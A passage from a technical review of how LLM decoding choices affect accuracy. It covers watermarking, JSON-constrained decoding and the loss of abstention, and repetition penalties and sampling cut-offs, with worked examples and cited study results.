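where p is the token's probability and g is its random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution. At δ = 0 this is ordinary Gumbel-max. At any higher value, averaged over keys, it is the same as sampling with the temperature multiplied by 1 + δ. A setting of 0.5 would lower a correct token with a single rival from 95% to 88%. If Ye and colleagues strengthened Gumbel-max in a similar way, they were comparing a warmer model with a cooler one, and the extra errors say little about distribution-preserving watermarks. Longer answers would also raise detectability, but then the two runs would differ in length.

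The detection rates give some reason to suspect a change of this sort. With settings that preserve probabilities, Rieff and colleagues detected 91.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's exam answers under Gumbel-max, 85.9% under SynthID and 83.8% under DiPmark. Those answers included long explanations. Ye and colleagues' answers should carry a weaker signal, because they were taken from a passage, which makes them more predictable, and were capped at 300 tokens. Yet all three watermarks reached 98% detection in their tests on the same model, which is hard to explain unless something else changed.

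### The conflict over SynthID

Different settings also explain much of the disagreement about SynthID. It did the least damage of the six watermarks in Ye and colleagues' main comparison, but the most damage to Phi-4's reasoning in Rieff and colleagues' audit. To reach the audit's 99% detectability, SynthID needed more than two candidates per match, and with that many it no longer guarantees that probabilities are preserved. The original SynthID design normally keeps two candidates and adjusts the number of rounds instead.

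| Candidates per match | Phi-4, detected | Phi-4, accuracy | UltraMedical-70B, detected | UltraMedical-70B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 81.5% | – | 86.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 81.2% | 67.4% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 96.3% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 79.3% | 98.8% | 76.8% |

One further step lowered UltraMedical-70B's accuracy to 63.1% and raised detection only to 99.2%. With two candidates, neither model's accuracy fell measurably, but the detector missed about half of Phi-4's answers and a third of UltraMedical-70B's. Developers who want to keep the guarantee therefore have to accept weaker detection or use the watermark only on longer or less predictable text.

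Ye and colleagues do not state how many candidates their SynthID-style watermark used. If they needed more than two candidates to reach 90% or 98%, their losses would not contradict the theorem either. The two studies' rankings could also differ even at identical settings, because one study counted wrong facts in short answers and the other counted flaws in medical reasoning.

### Penalties, cut-offs and the order of steps

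Both the marked and unmarked runs in Ye and colleagues' tests used a repetition penalty of 1.1 as well as the ban on repeated three-token sequences. Some software also applies such rules to the prompt, which would discourage a model from copying a date or name from the passage. Ye and colleagues do not say whether their software did. One example suggests that the ban, at least, did not apply to the prompt, because the unmarked model copied the citation "2023 WL 183472 (9th Cir.)" exactly, and that string is almost certainly longer than three tokens.

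The penalty was the same in both runs, so it cannot create a gap between them by itself. If the decoder applies the penalty before the watermark, the watermark preserves the penalised probabilities, and expected accuracy stays equal. The order also matters for the sampling cut-offs. Ye and colleagues kept the 40 most probable tokens and then the smallest set with at least 90% of the probability.

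Suppose the correct token has a probability of 92% and the only alternative has 8%. Without a watermark, the 90% cut-off removes the alternative, so the answer is always right. If one round of the two-candidate tournament is applied before the cut-off, the alternative has the higher score one time in four, and the correct token's probability drops to 0.92², or 84.6%. That is below the cut-off, so the alternative stays in and is chosen 15.4% of the time in those cases. Over all keys, the chance of a right answer falls from 100% to 96.2%. After many rounds it approaches 92%, the same as with no cut-off.

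In this arrangement, the watermark preserves the model's original probabilities, but the watermarked run loses some of the benefit that the cut-off gives the unmarked run. The loss would appear on every model and grow with the strength of the watermark, which is the pattern Ye and colleagues found. This remains a conjecture because their formulas apply the watermark to the model's own scores and then select a token, without showing where the cut-offs are applied. Rieff and colleagues sampled without limiting the number of candidate tokens and saw no consistent loss of accuracy, which fits the conjecture but could have other causes.

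### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive test would use the same temperature, penalties, cut-offs and maximum length with and without the watermark, and would apply the watermark last. SynthID would use two candidates per match, and Gumbel-max would run in its original form, however detectable the result. The model would answer the same 1,000 questions once under each of, say, 50 secret keys, and another 50 times without a watermark.

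Ye and colleagues do not report how many answers change by chance, which comparing unmarked runs with each other would show. Rieff and colleagues did vary the key in their experiment with planted first sentences, but only for the green-list and perplexity-budget watermarks, which did not preserve probabilities at the strengths they used.

If the marked runs match the unmarked ones on average but vary more among themselves, the choice of key matters, and a company could test a key before adopting it. If the marked runs average 3 or 4 points lower, the watermark as implemented does not preserve the probabilities that the unmarked model samples from. With as many changed answers as δ-reweighting produced, the difference between one marked run and one unmarked run has a standard error of about 1 point. Fifty independent pairs would reduce that to about 0.15, or somewhat more if results vary by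 key, which is precise enough to detect a loss of 3 or 4 points. Another set of runs, with a new secret key for every reply, would help find the cause, because shared random numbers could not explain any loss that remained.

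## Is it the constraint or the requested format that lowers accuracy?

Unlike distribution-preserving watermarks, constrained decoding deliberately changes a model's probabilities. It blocks any output that doesn't fit a required format, often JSON, which stores values under named fields. Developers usually ask for the format in the prompt as well. Accuracy sometimes falls as a result, and since 2024 researchers have disagreed about whether the constraint or the prompt is responsible.

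Most of the evidence suggests that the requested format, rather than the constraint, lowers accuracy. But the argument that the constraint is harmless is based only on the number of correct answers. A constraint can turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer without changing that number.

### How the mask works

Suppose a program needs a reply such as {"city": "Canberra"}. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields a reply must have and the kind of value each can hold. As the model writes, software called a grammar engine works out which tokens could come next. At the start only an opening brace fits, so the engine masks, or blocks, every other token. For the city's name, the schema may allow any text or only names from a list.

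As a formula, the masking and rescaling look like this:

p_masked(token) = p(token) × [1 if the token is allowed, 0 if not] / Z

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the model gives the opening brace 0.6 and "The" 0.4, then Z is 0.6 and the brace's probability becomes 1. Without a mask, the model might open with a greeting or leave out a bracket, and a repetition penalty makes such slips likelier because JSON reuses the same punctuation.

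### The 2024 dispute over prompts

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported large drops in accuracy on reasoning tasks. They compared free-text answers with JSON obtained either by asking for it in the prompt or by switching on "JSON mode", which they assumed works by masking. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

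| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

JSON mode did worst in five of the six rows. Tam and colleagues found that the order of the fields was one reason. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. Because a model writes from left to right, the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

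Some of the loss came from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt asked for JSON with named fields, but 60% of those replies could not be read as JSON, which a decoding mask would have prevented. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, JSON mode often raised accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, choosing among 49 diseases, scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode.

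Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. He found in the experiment's recorded data that the JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, while the free-text prompt spelled out the expected format. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that described the JSON fields and, for Last Letter, gave a worked example. Accuracy was 77% without the constraint and 78% with it on GSM8K, 73% and 77% on Last Letter, and 41% and 44% on a task about tracking swapped objects.

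The Last Letter test has only 150 questions, so a gap of 4 points is six questions and could be chance. Kurt's schema also required exactly four capital letters, which reveals something about the answer. The rerun is therefore better evidence against a large loss in accuracy than for a gain. It also shows that the prompt matters, since without a mask the JSON prompt scored 7 points higher than the free-text prompt.

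Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, repeated the three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts and four grammar engines:

| Engine | Last Letter | Swapped objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered any score. Guidance ranked first, which readers may want to discount because the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, but the results from the other three engines support the same conclusion. Both replies come from people with a stake in constrained decoding, and both tested one 8-billion-parameter model on tasks with short answers.

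### Testing the request and the mask separately

Running the same prompt with and without a mask isolates the mask's effect. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports this comparison for six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it.

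Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the format was only requested, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask. Lee and colleagues link the loss of accuracy to shorter reasoning. 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and answers changed most often when the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

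In some cases the mask lowered accuracy substantially, which the averages don't show. On mathematics, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when asked for JSON and 12.7 when the mask was also applied, while SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. The worst case was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 2.7 points on mathematics when asked for XML and 59.4 when the decoder enforced it. Under the mask, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt and grammar, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model only for enforced JSON.

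Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or no accuracy in these tests, with or without a mask. But *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a large drop for Haiku 4.5 without a mask. Fan asked for a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and capped replies at 2,048 tokens. Haiku's accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and about half of its replies reached the cap. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. A shorter template with a single reasoning field did not lower its accuracy.

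Accuracy fell less for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% with the long template, although later reruns of the template gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in Anthropic's service. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a set of competition problems. It lost ten correct answers and gained three, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Valid output with the wrong contents

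Very small models are the hardest case for constrained decoding because they need the most help with the format and have the least spare capability. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short synthetic problems, first asking for JSON and then enforcing a schema with only an answer field.

| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
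| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and a program can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall from 19.7% to 11.0% overstates the loss to a user, because many of the right answers in the first column were in JSON that a program would reject. Usable right answers fell by 1 point. The last row shows a bigger change. Before enforcement, a program could reject the 38.5% of replies that were malformed and try again. Afterwards, it would accept every reply, though nearly nine in ten were wrong.

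The answer-only schema also kept the models from writing out their reasoning. In a smaller test on four models, Ray found that adding a reasoning field to the schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the problem before applying the constraint raised it to 40.7%. The constraint did not lower every model's accuracy. SmolLM2 became more accurate under the schema because it did so badly when only asked for JSON.

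In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its replies fitted the schema whether or not the decoder enforced it, but enforcement reduced the share with correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries produced under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes.

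Ray did not isolate the cause. The errors were confined to one number, whereas a general loss of ability should have affected dates and names too. This suggests a narrower fault, perhaps in how the engine and the model handle digits. Ray's published prompt does not list the required fields, yet every unconstrained reply contained them, so the model probably received instructions that the paper leaves out. Without them, readers cannot check that the two runs used the same prompt.

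### Eleven models and three kinds of constraint

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with eleven open-weight models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the problems, and the largest only extracted answers from other models' text. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which fix the layout, from validity constraints, which rule out impossible answers. On Last Letter, for instance, a validity constraint requires the answer to have exactly four letters.

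They compared two layouts. In one, the whole reply was JSON, with a field for the reasoning. In the other, the model reasoned in free text and then gave the answer in JSON. These are some of the Last Letter results:

| Model | All JSON: no mask | All JSON: format | All JSON: format and validity | Free reasoning: no mask | Free reasoning: format | Free reasoning: format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
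| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

For a given layout, adding a mask never lowered these scores, but changing the layout could have a large effect. With both constraints in force, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% in one layout and 71.0% in the other. Kurt had got 77% from the same model on the same task with the whole reply in JSON, after showing it a worked example, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do. Such large differences under similar masks are strong evidence that the prompt and layout caused most of the accuracy loss in the earlier studies.

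How much masking raises scores depends on how replies are graded. Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply in the wrong format as wrong, even if it was correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. That explains some of the low scores in the first column, and it means that a format mask can raise scores just by putting answers in the required format. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer wherever they could find it, and in their tests the mask lowered scores by 1.6 points on average.

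Validity constraints gave the largest gain with free reasoning, where Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points, the maximum the paper reports. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". When the constraint required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". On GSM8K, the constraint mainly changed answers such as "28.00" to "28", which is marked correct but is no truer.

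A third kind of constraint forced the reasoning to open with "Let's think step by step". It usually helped, but one model lost 6.6 points on competition mathematics.

### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and let the correct answer be one particular sequence of T tokens. Without a mask, the probability P of that answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At each step the mask divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, the total for all allowed tokens. If the schema permits the correct answer, then

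P_masked(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is above 0 and at most 1, so their product is at most 1, and dividing an answer's probability by it cannot lower that probability. For example, if the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a 40% chance. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.8 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, the chance rises to 0.40 / 0.72, or 56%. The mask also cannot change a greedy answer whose tokens are all allowed, because the most likely token at each step remains the most likely after the mask removes others.

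The proof is sound, but its conditions exclude several of the failures above. GPT-5.4-nano's collapse happened while the mask covered both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning was not fixed. The XML grammar in that test also barred < and > from the reasoning, so the model could not write inequalities in the usual way.

The proof also assumes that only one string counts as correct. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would write "89,000" where the schema accepts only digits. With the comma blocked, it might write "890000". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "89" the comma has probability 0.7, "000" has 0.1 and "0000" has 0.2. If "89,000" and "89000" both count as correct, blocking the comma lowers accuracy from 80% to 33%. If only "89000" counts, as the proof assumes, accuracy rises from 10% to 33%.

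A constraint can also lower accuracy when the schema excludes the correct answer or the engine blocks it by mistake. In a standard test suite with 45 categories of JSON Schema features, Geng and colleagues found that the four engines each rejected valid output in 5 to 18 categories. Nguyen and colleagues tested a deliberate mismatch by asking four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask permitted only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

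### The missing "I don't know"

Even when all its conditions hold, the proof is about the probability of the correct answer and nothing else. Suppose that a model asked for a capital city would reply "I don't know" with probability 0.5, name the right city with probability 0.3 and name a wrong one with probability 0.2. The schema admits only cities. The allowed answers total 0.5, so the mask divides each of them by 0.5:

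| Reply | No mask | Only cities allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right city | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong city | 20% | 40% |
| "I don't know" | 50% | 0% |

Accuracy doubles, which the proof allows, but wrong answers also double and abstention disappears. Among the replies that name a city, 60% are right in both columns. The probability of the right city rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which would also change any confidence figure based on it.

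Whether the user is better off depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, this mask raises the average score from 0.1 to 0.2. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the mask lowers the average from −0.1 to −0.2. The break-even penalty is 1.5 points, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A quiz player should therefore benefit from this mask, but someone filling in a medical record probably would not.

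The problem is worse when the question has no answer, as when a form requires a date that the source document doesn't give. The correct reply is then "unknown", but the schema doesn't allow it, so any reply that fits the schema is wrong.

### Masking one token at a time

A mask can also distort the choice among the permitted answers, because it filters each token regardless of what is likely to follow. Suppose the right answer is Boston and the schema accepts only Boston and New Orleans. The model's probabilities are 0.55 for New York, 0.35 for Boston and 0.10 for New Orleans. At the first step, "New" has a probability of 0.65 and "Boston" 0.35, and the mask permits both. If the decoder picks "New", the mask blocks "York" and leaves only "Orleans".

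| Answer | No mask | Token-by-token mask | Model's own probabilities, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Boston | 35% | 35% | 78% |
| New Orleans | 10% | 65% | 22% |

The mask shifts New York's probability to New Orleans only because the two names start with the same word. Boston is no less likely than before, so the proof holds, but the user misses the much larger gain in the last column. New Orleans, the model's least likely answer without the constraint, is now its most frequent, even though the constraint looks like a neutral filter.

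Grammar-aligned decoding aims for that last column. It keeps the model's relative probabilities for whole outputs and removes only the invalid ones:

p_aligned(output) = p(output) / total probability of all valid outputs

The simplest way to sample valid replies in the model's own proportions is to draw complete replies without a mask and discard those that break the rules, but this is slow if most of them do. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, a 2025 paper, describes a correction during generation that multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a reply continuing from that token will be valid. After "New" that chance is 0.10 / 0.65, or 15%, and after "Boston" it is 100%. The weights become 0.10 and 0.35, which rescale to 22% and 78%.

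For real grammars, nobody can compute that chance exactly for every partial reply, so the practical methods estimate it. One of them, ASAp, learns from earlier samples which openings tend to fail. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports output closer to the model's own distribution than ASAp's on four sets of tasks. On two of them, ASAp did about as well as plain masking.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this could recover. Lee and colleagues argue that it can't be much, since the mask added little to the accuracy loss in their tests. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the mask for pushing models toward output that fits the format but is wrong. They had the model write an unconstrained draft first and then applied the mask to a second version, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%. But the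 draft also gives the model room to reason, so the gain fits Lee and colleagues' explanation equally well.

Grammar-aligned decoding would not restore "I don't know" as a possible answer, because it removes every reply that the schema excludes, just as the ordinary mask does. In the capital-city example, both methods therefore give the same 60% and 40%.

### Required fields and invented values

*PhantomFill* (2026) showed that models invent values when a schema has required fields but the material needed to complete them is withheld. Claude Sonnet made up the mood of a social-media discussion in 90% of trials. Telling models not to fabricate mostly failed when the fields were required, except with Phi-4 and Claude Opus.

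The task made a large difference. When the models were asked to fill in the words of a customer who had never spoken, the Claude models invented nothing. Haiku and Sonnet each refused in ordinary prose in all 20 trials, and Opus returned JSON in its own format with the status "insufficient_data". None of these replies fitted the schema, so the decoder can't have been enforcing it token by token. If it had, the models could have declined only in ways the fields permitted.

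Models invented values most often in required fields that had a fixed list of values and no option such as "unknown". According to *PhantomFill*, a simple check for such fields would have flagged every case in which a model fabricated 100% of the time. Some instructions make the problem worse. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a missing required field with the first value on the list if the schema gives no default. If the list were "paid, unpaid", an invoice that didn't mention payment would be recorded as paid.

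Adding "unknown" to the list may not be enough, because the prompt also has to offer the option. In the capital-city example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "I don't know" and 0.02 to the word "unknown". A mask that permits cities and "unknown" would produce "unknown" only 4% of the time, because it does not transfer the probability of "I don't know" to a different wording with the same meaning.

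To find out whether the option to leave a field empty works, a developer needs a test that rewards using it. Two data-extraction benchmarks from 2026, both called ExtractBench, do this. The February *ExtractBench* counts inventing a value and overlooking one as different errors, because only the first puts false information into a database. The July *ExtractBench* rewards leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it, and penalizes filling it in.

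## Do penalties and sampling cut-offs fall on the words that carry facts?

Unlike constrained decoding, penalties and sampling cut-offs don't require the output to follow a set format. A penalty can make a correct name or number that has already appeared less likely than a wrong one, whereas a cut-off never removes the most likely token. In the tests below, penalties damaged JSON and code, and cut-offs mostly helped small models with mathematics. There is little direct evidence on how either affects factual answers.

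### Three penalties and the text they count

Suppose a token with logit z has already appeared n times. The three common penalties change its logit as follows:

- Repetition penalty: z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if z is negative
- Presence penalty: z − α
- Frequency penalty: z − α × n

θ and α set the strength of the penalties, and θ = 1 or α = 0 means no penalty. The frequency penalty grows each time a word is repeated. At α = 0.3, a name that has appeared ten times loses 3 from its logit. If the only alternative is a name that has not yet appeared, this lowers the repeated name's probability from 95% to 50%.

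The penalties also differ in which text they cover. In vLLM, a program for running models on servers, the presence and frequency penalties cover only the text the model has generated, while the repetition penalty also covers the prompt. The repetition penalty in the Transformers library covers the prompt by default too, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, though a developer can exclude it. When a model summarises a report under this default, the penalty applies to the names and figures in the report.

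Hugging Face warns that if its library bans repeated two-word sequences, an article about New York might include the city's name only once. The ban also covers the prompt, so if the user's question contains "New York", the answer can't include the name at all.

### An arbitrary zero point

The repetition penalty depends on whether a logit is positive, but the zero point of the logits is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. In the earlier example, the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne were 2, 1 and 0, which gave Canberra 66.5%. If "Canberra" has already appeared and θ is 1.3, the result depends on the zero point:

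| Logits before the penalty | Canberra's logit after | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.54 | 55.6% | 32.5% |
| 7, 6, 5 | 5.38 | 28.3% | 52.4% |
| −3, −4, −5 | −3.90 | 44.7% | 40.4% |

The model and what it has learned about Australia are the same in all three rows, but the penalty in the second row makes Sydney the most likely answer.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested whether shifting every logit by the same constant changes the output under a repetition penalty. Five models with up to 7 billion parameters each continued 200 Wikipedia extracts twice with greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model. A presence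 penalty left the runs identical, because it subtracts the same amount whether a logit is positive or negative.

Those percentages overstate how many token choices the zero point changed directly. Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different texts, and nearly all later tokens differ too. On four of the five models, the median first difference came between the fourth and tenth tokens. A different token is also not necessarily worse, since these continuations had no single right answer.

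Logits have different zero points in different models. Hollows found that 17% of the repeated tokens had positive logits in GPT-2, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The typical top logit in GPT-2 was about −161, so a penalty of 1.3 would lower it by 48, effectively banning the token. How well a penalty setting works on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

### When a repeated name loses first place

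Suppose the most likely token has a positive logit z and has already appeared, while the runner-up is new and trails by a gap g. The penalty lowers the leader to z / θ and leaves the runner-up at z − g. The leader loses first place when

z / θ < z − g, which rearranges to g < z × (1 − 1/θ)

The table turns this condition into probabilities, assuming a single rival. Under greedy decoding, a repeated token loses its place if its original probability was below the figure shown:

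| Logit of the correct token | θ = 1.1 | θ = 1.2 | θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.3% | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 93.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Hollows measured a typical top logit between 13 and 25 on every model except GPT-2, so the middle row is the most realistic.

Suppose a report states that a bridge opened in 1987, and a user asks a model for the year. The token "1987" has a logit of 20, and "1988", which isn't in the report, has a logit of 17. Without a penalty, the right year has a 95% chance. If the penalty covers the prompt, the chance falls to 77% at θ = 1.1, 42% at 1.2 and 17% at 1.3. At 1.2 and 1.3, greedy decoding gives the wrong year, even though the right one is in the prompt and was much more likely before the penalty.

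If the report mentions both years, however, the penalty lowers both logits without changing their order, so "1987" stays ahead. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide the problem. All the options appear in the prompt, so a penalty that covers the prompt can't change their order. In an open question, the wrong answers are often new words, whose logits the penalty doesn't lower.

Hollows tested the condition on computer code written by StarCoder2-7B. Across 48,919 positions, the condition predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.999 whether the penalty would change the model's choice. Recurring punctuation makes JSON vulnerable for the same reason. On 200 real-world schemas, raising θ from 1 to 1.3 cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of valid output from 97% to 23%. The penalty alone caused this drop, as the zero point was unchanged. A decoding mask could have protected the brackets but not the values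 between them.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, sets θ to 1.1 by default. At that setting, 95.5% of the JSON was still valid, but the same model solved 47% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, down from 59%. Hollows did not measure factual accuracy, but this drop may be the closest available evidence of how θ affects copied facts, because code has to reuse its variable names exactly, much as a summary has to reuse the names in its source.

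Applying the penalty to log probabilities instead of raw logits removes the dependence on the zero point. This is equivalent to raising each repeated token's probability to the power θ and rescaling. A repeated token with a 95% probability, competing with one token that hasn't appeared yet, would then stay the most likely until θ reached about 58. With this version, 97% of the JSON stayed valid at θ = 1.3, but it suppresses repetition much less at the same setting. When Hollows adjusted the two versions to suppress repetition equally, they scored about the same on quality, so the damage seems to depend on how much repetition the penalty removes rather than on the formula.

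### Claims that penalties reduce invention

Some researchers expect penalties to make text more factual. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, combined greedy decoding with a repetition penalty on GPT-2 XL and concluded that this reduces hallucination, meaning invented content. They reason that a penalty breaks up repetition without the randomness of sampling. But they acknowledge that they did not specifically test factual accuracy, and their own example suggests a risk. The prompt states that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii, then begins a new sentence, "He was born in". The penalty lowers the scores of "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", the two words that would complete the sentence correctly.

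Transformers also offers the reverse setting, which makes words from the prompt more likely. Hugging Face describes it as a way to avoid hallucination in tasks such as summarising. In its example, a model with 560 million parameters completes "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was" with "not mentioned". With the setting at 1.2, the model names Bob instead. This is only one example from a small model, but the setting replaced a correct abstention with an answer the prompt doesn't support.

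A penalty can help when a model would otherwise loop without reaching an answer. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested two open-weight reasoning models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on graduate science questions and competition mathematics. The frequency penalty did badly even at low strengths. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the deduction for a common token such as a full stop grows with each use until the model has to avoid it. The repetition penalty worked better because it counts each token only once, but at low temperatures up to about 4% of replies still got stuck in loops, depending on the model and task.

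Ginart and colleagues' alternative borrows from file compression. It penalises a token most when it would continue a repeated phrase, and it ignores anything more than about 500 tokens back. It almost eliminated loops without lowering benchmark scores. At the settings they used, it can lower a repeated token's logit relative to a new token's by at most about 2.7, so a repeated name competing with one new token remains the most likely choice if its probability before the penalty is above 94%. The deduction doesn't grow with the logit or the number of uses, which makes this penalty safer for a name that recurs throughout a long answer. They did not test whether the models copied names and figures correctly from a source.

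### Banned words

A large enough penalty on a word bans it. Developers use bans to keep out offensive words or stock phrases, but the model still has to write something in their place. In an example from Hugging Face, a small Qwen model completes "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump". When the developer subtracts 10 from the logit of "Trump", the model writes "John Harper" just as fluently, without stopping or expressing doubt. The subtraction had no effect until the developer applied it to the version of the word that begins with a space, so a ban can easily miss some forms of a word.

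Banning hedges could make answers less truthful without changing their accuracy. Suppose that after "The capital is" a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "probably", 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney", and that after "probably" it assigns 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.4 to "Sydney". It names the right city 60% of the time whether or not the developer bans "probably", but the ban removes the warning that half of its answers would otherwise carry.

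"Wait" is a different case, because reasoning models often use it to begin rechecking a step. Banning it might end a pointless loop or prevent a useful correction. None of the studies discussed here measured how banning "wait", hedges or stock phrases affects accuracy.

### Randomness and factual errors

Temperature and cut-offs determine how often the model departs from its first choice, whether or not a word has already appeared. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the probability the model gives its first choice. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gives its first choice a probability of 0.60 every time. On average, greedy decoding gets 60 right and sampling gets 52. Sampling picks the first choice 60 times, and 36 of those answers are right. It picks the other answer 40 times, and 16 of those are right. If the probability is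 0.99 instead, greedy decoding gets 99 right and sampling gets about 98.

Early results fit this pattern. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue factual statements and counted the names, dates and similar items that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For a model with 530 billion parameters, the error rate was 20.9% under greedy decoding and 33.3% under top-p sampling at 0.9. For a model with 126 million, the rates were 48.6% and 63.7%. A true fact counts as an error if the article omits it, so the rates are better for comparing methods than for estimating how much was false. Under greedy decoding, however, about 16% of the largest model's continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.1% under sampling.

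To get some of both benefits, they proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which makes the cut-off stricter as a sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

In this formula, t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting cut-off, λ controls how fast the cut-off shrinks, and ω is its lowest value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 at the first token, 0.59 at the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards, and it resets at the next sentence. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings reduced the error rate from 52.4% under ordinary top-p sampling to 42.1%. That is close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding, with much less repetition than greedy decoding produces. The rule is based on the assumption that facts come late in a sentence, so a date at the start of a sentence is still sampled with almost the full randomness.

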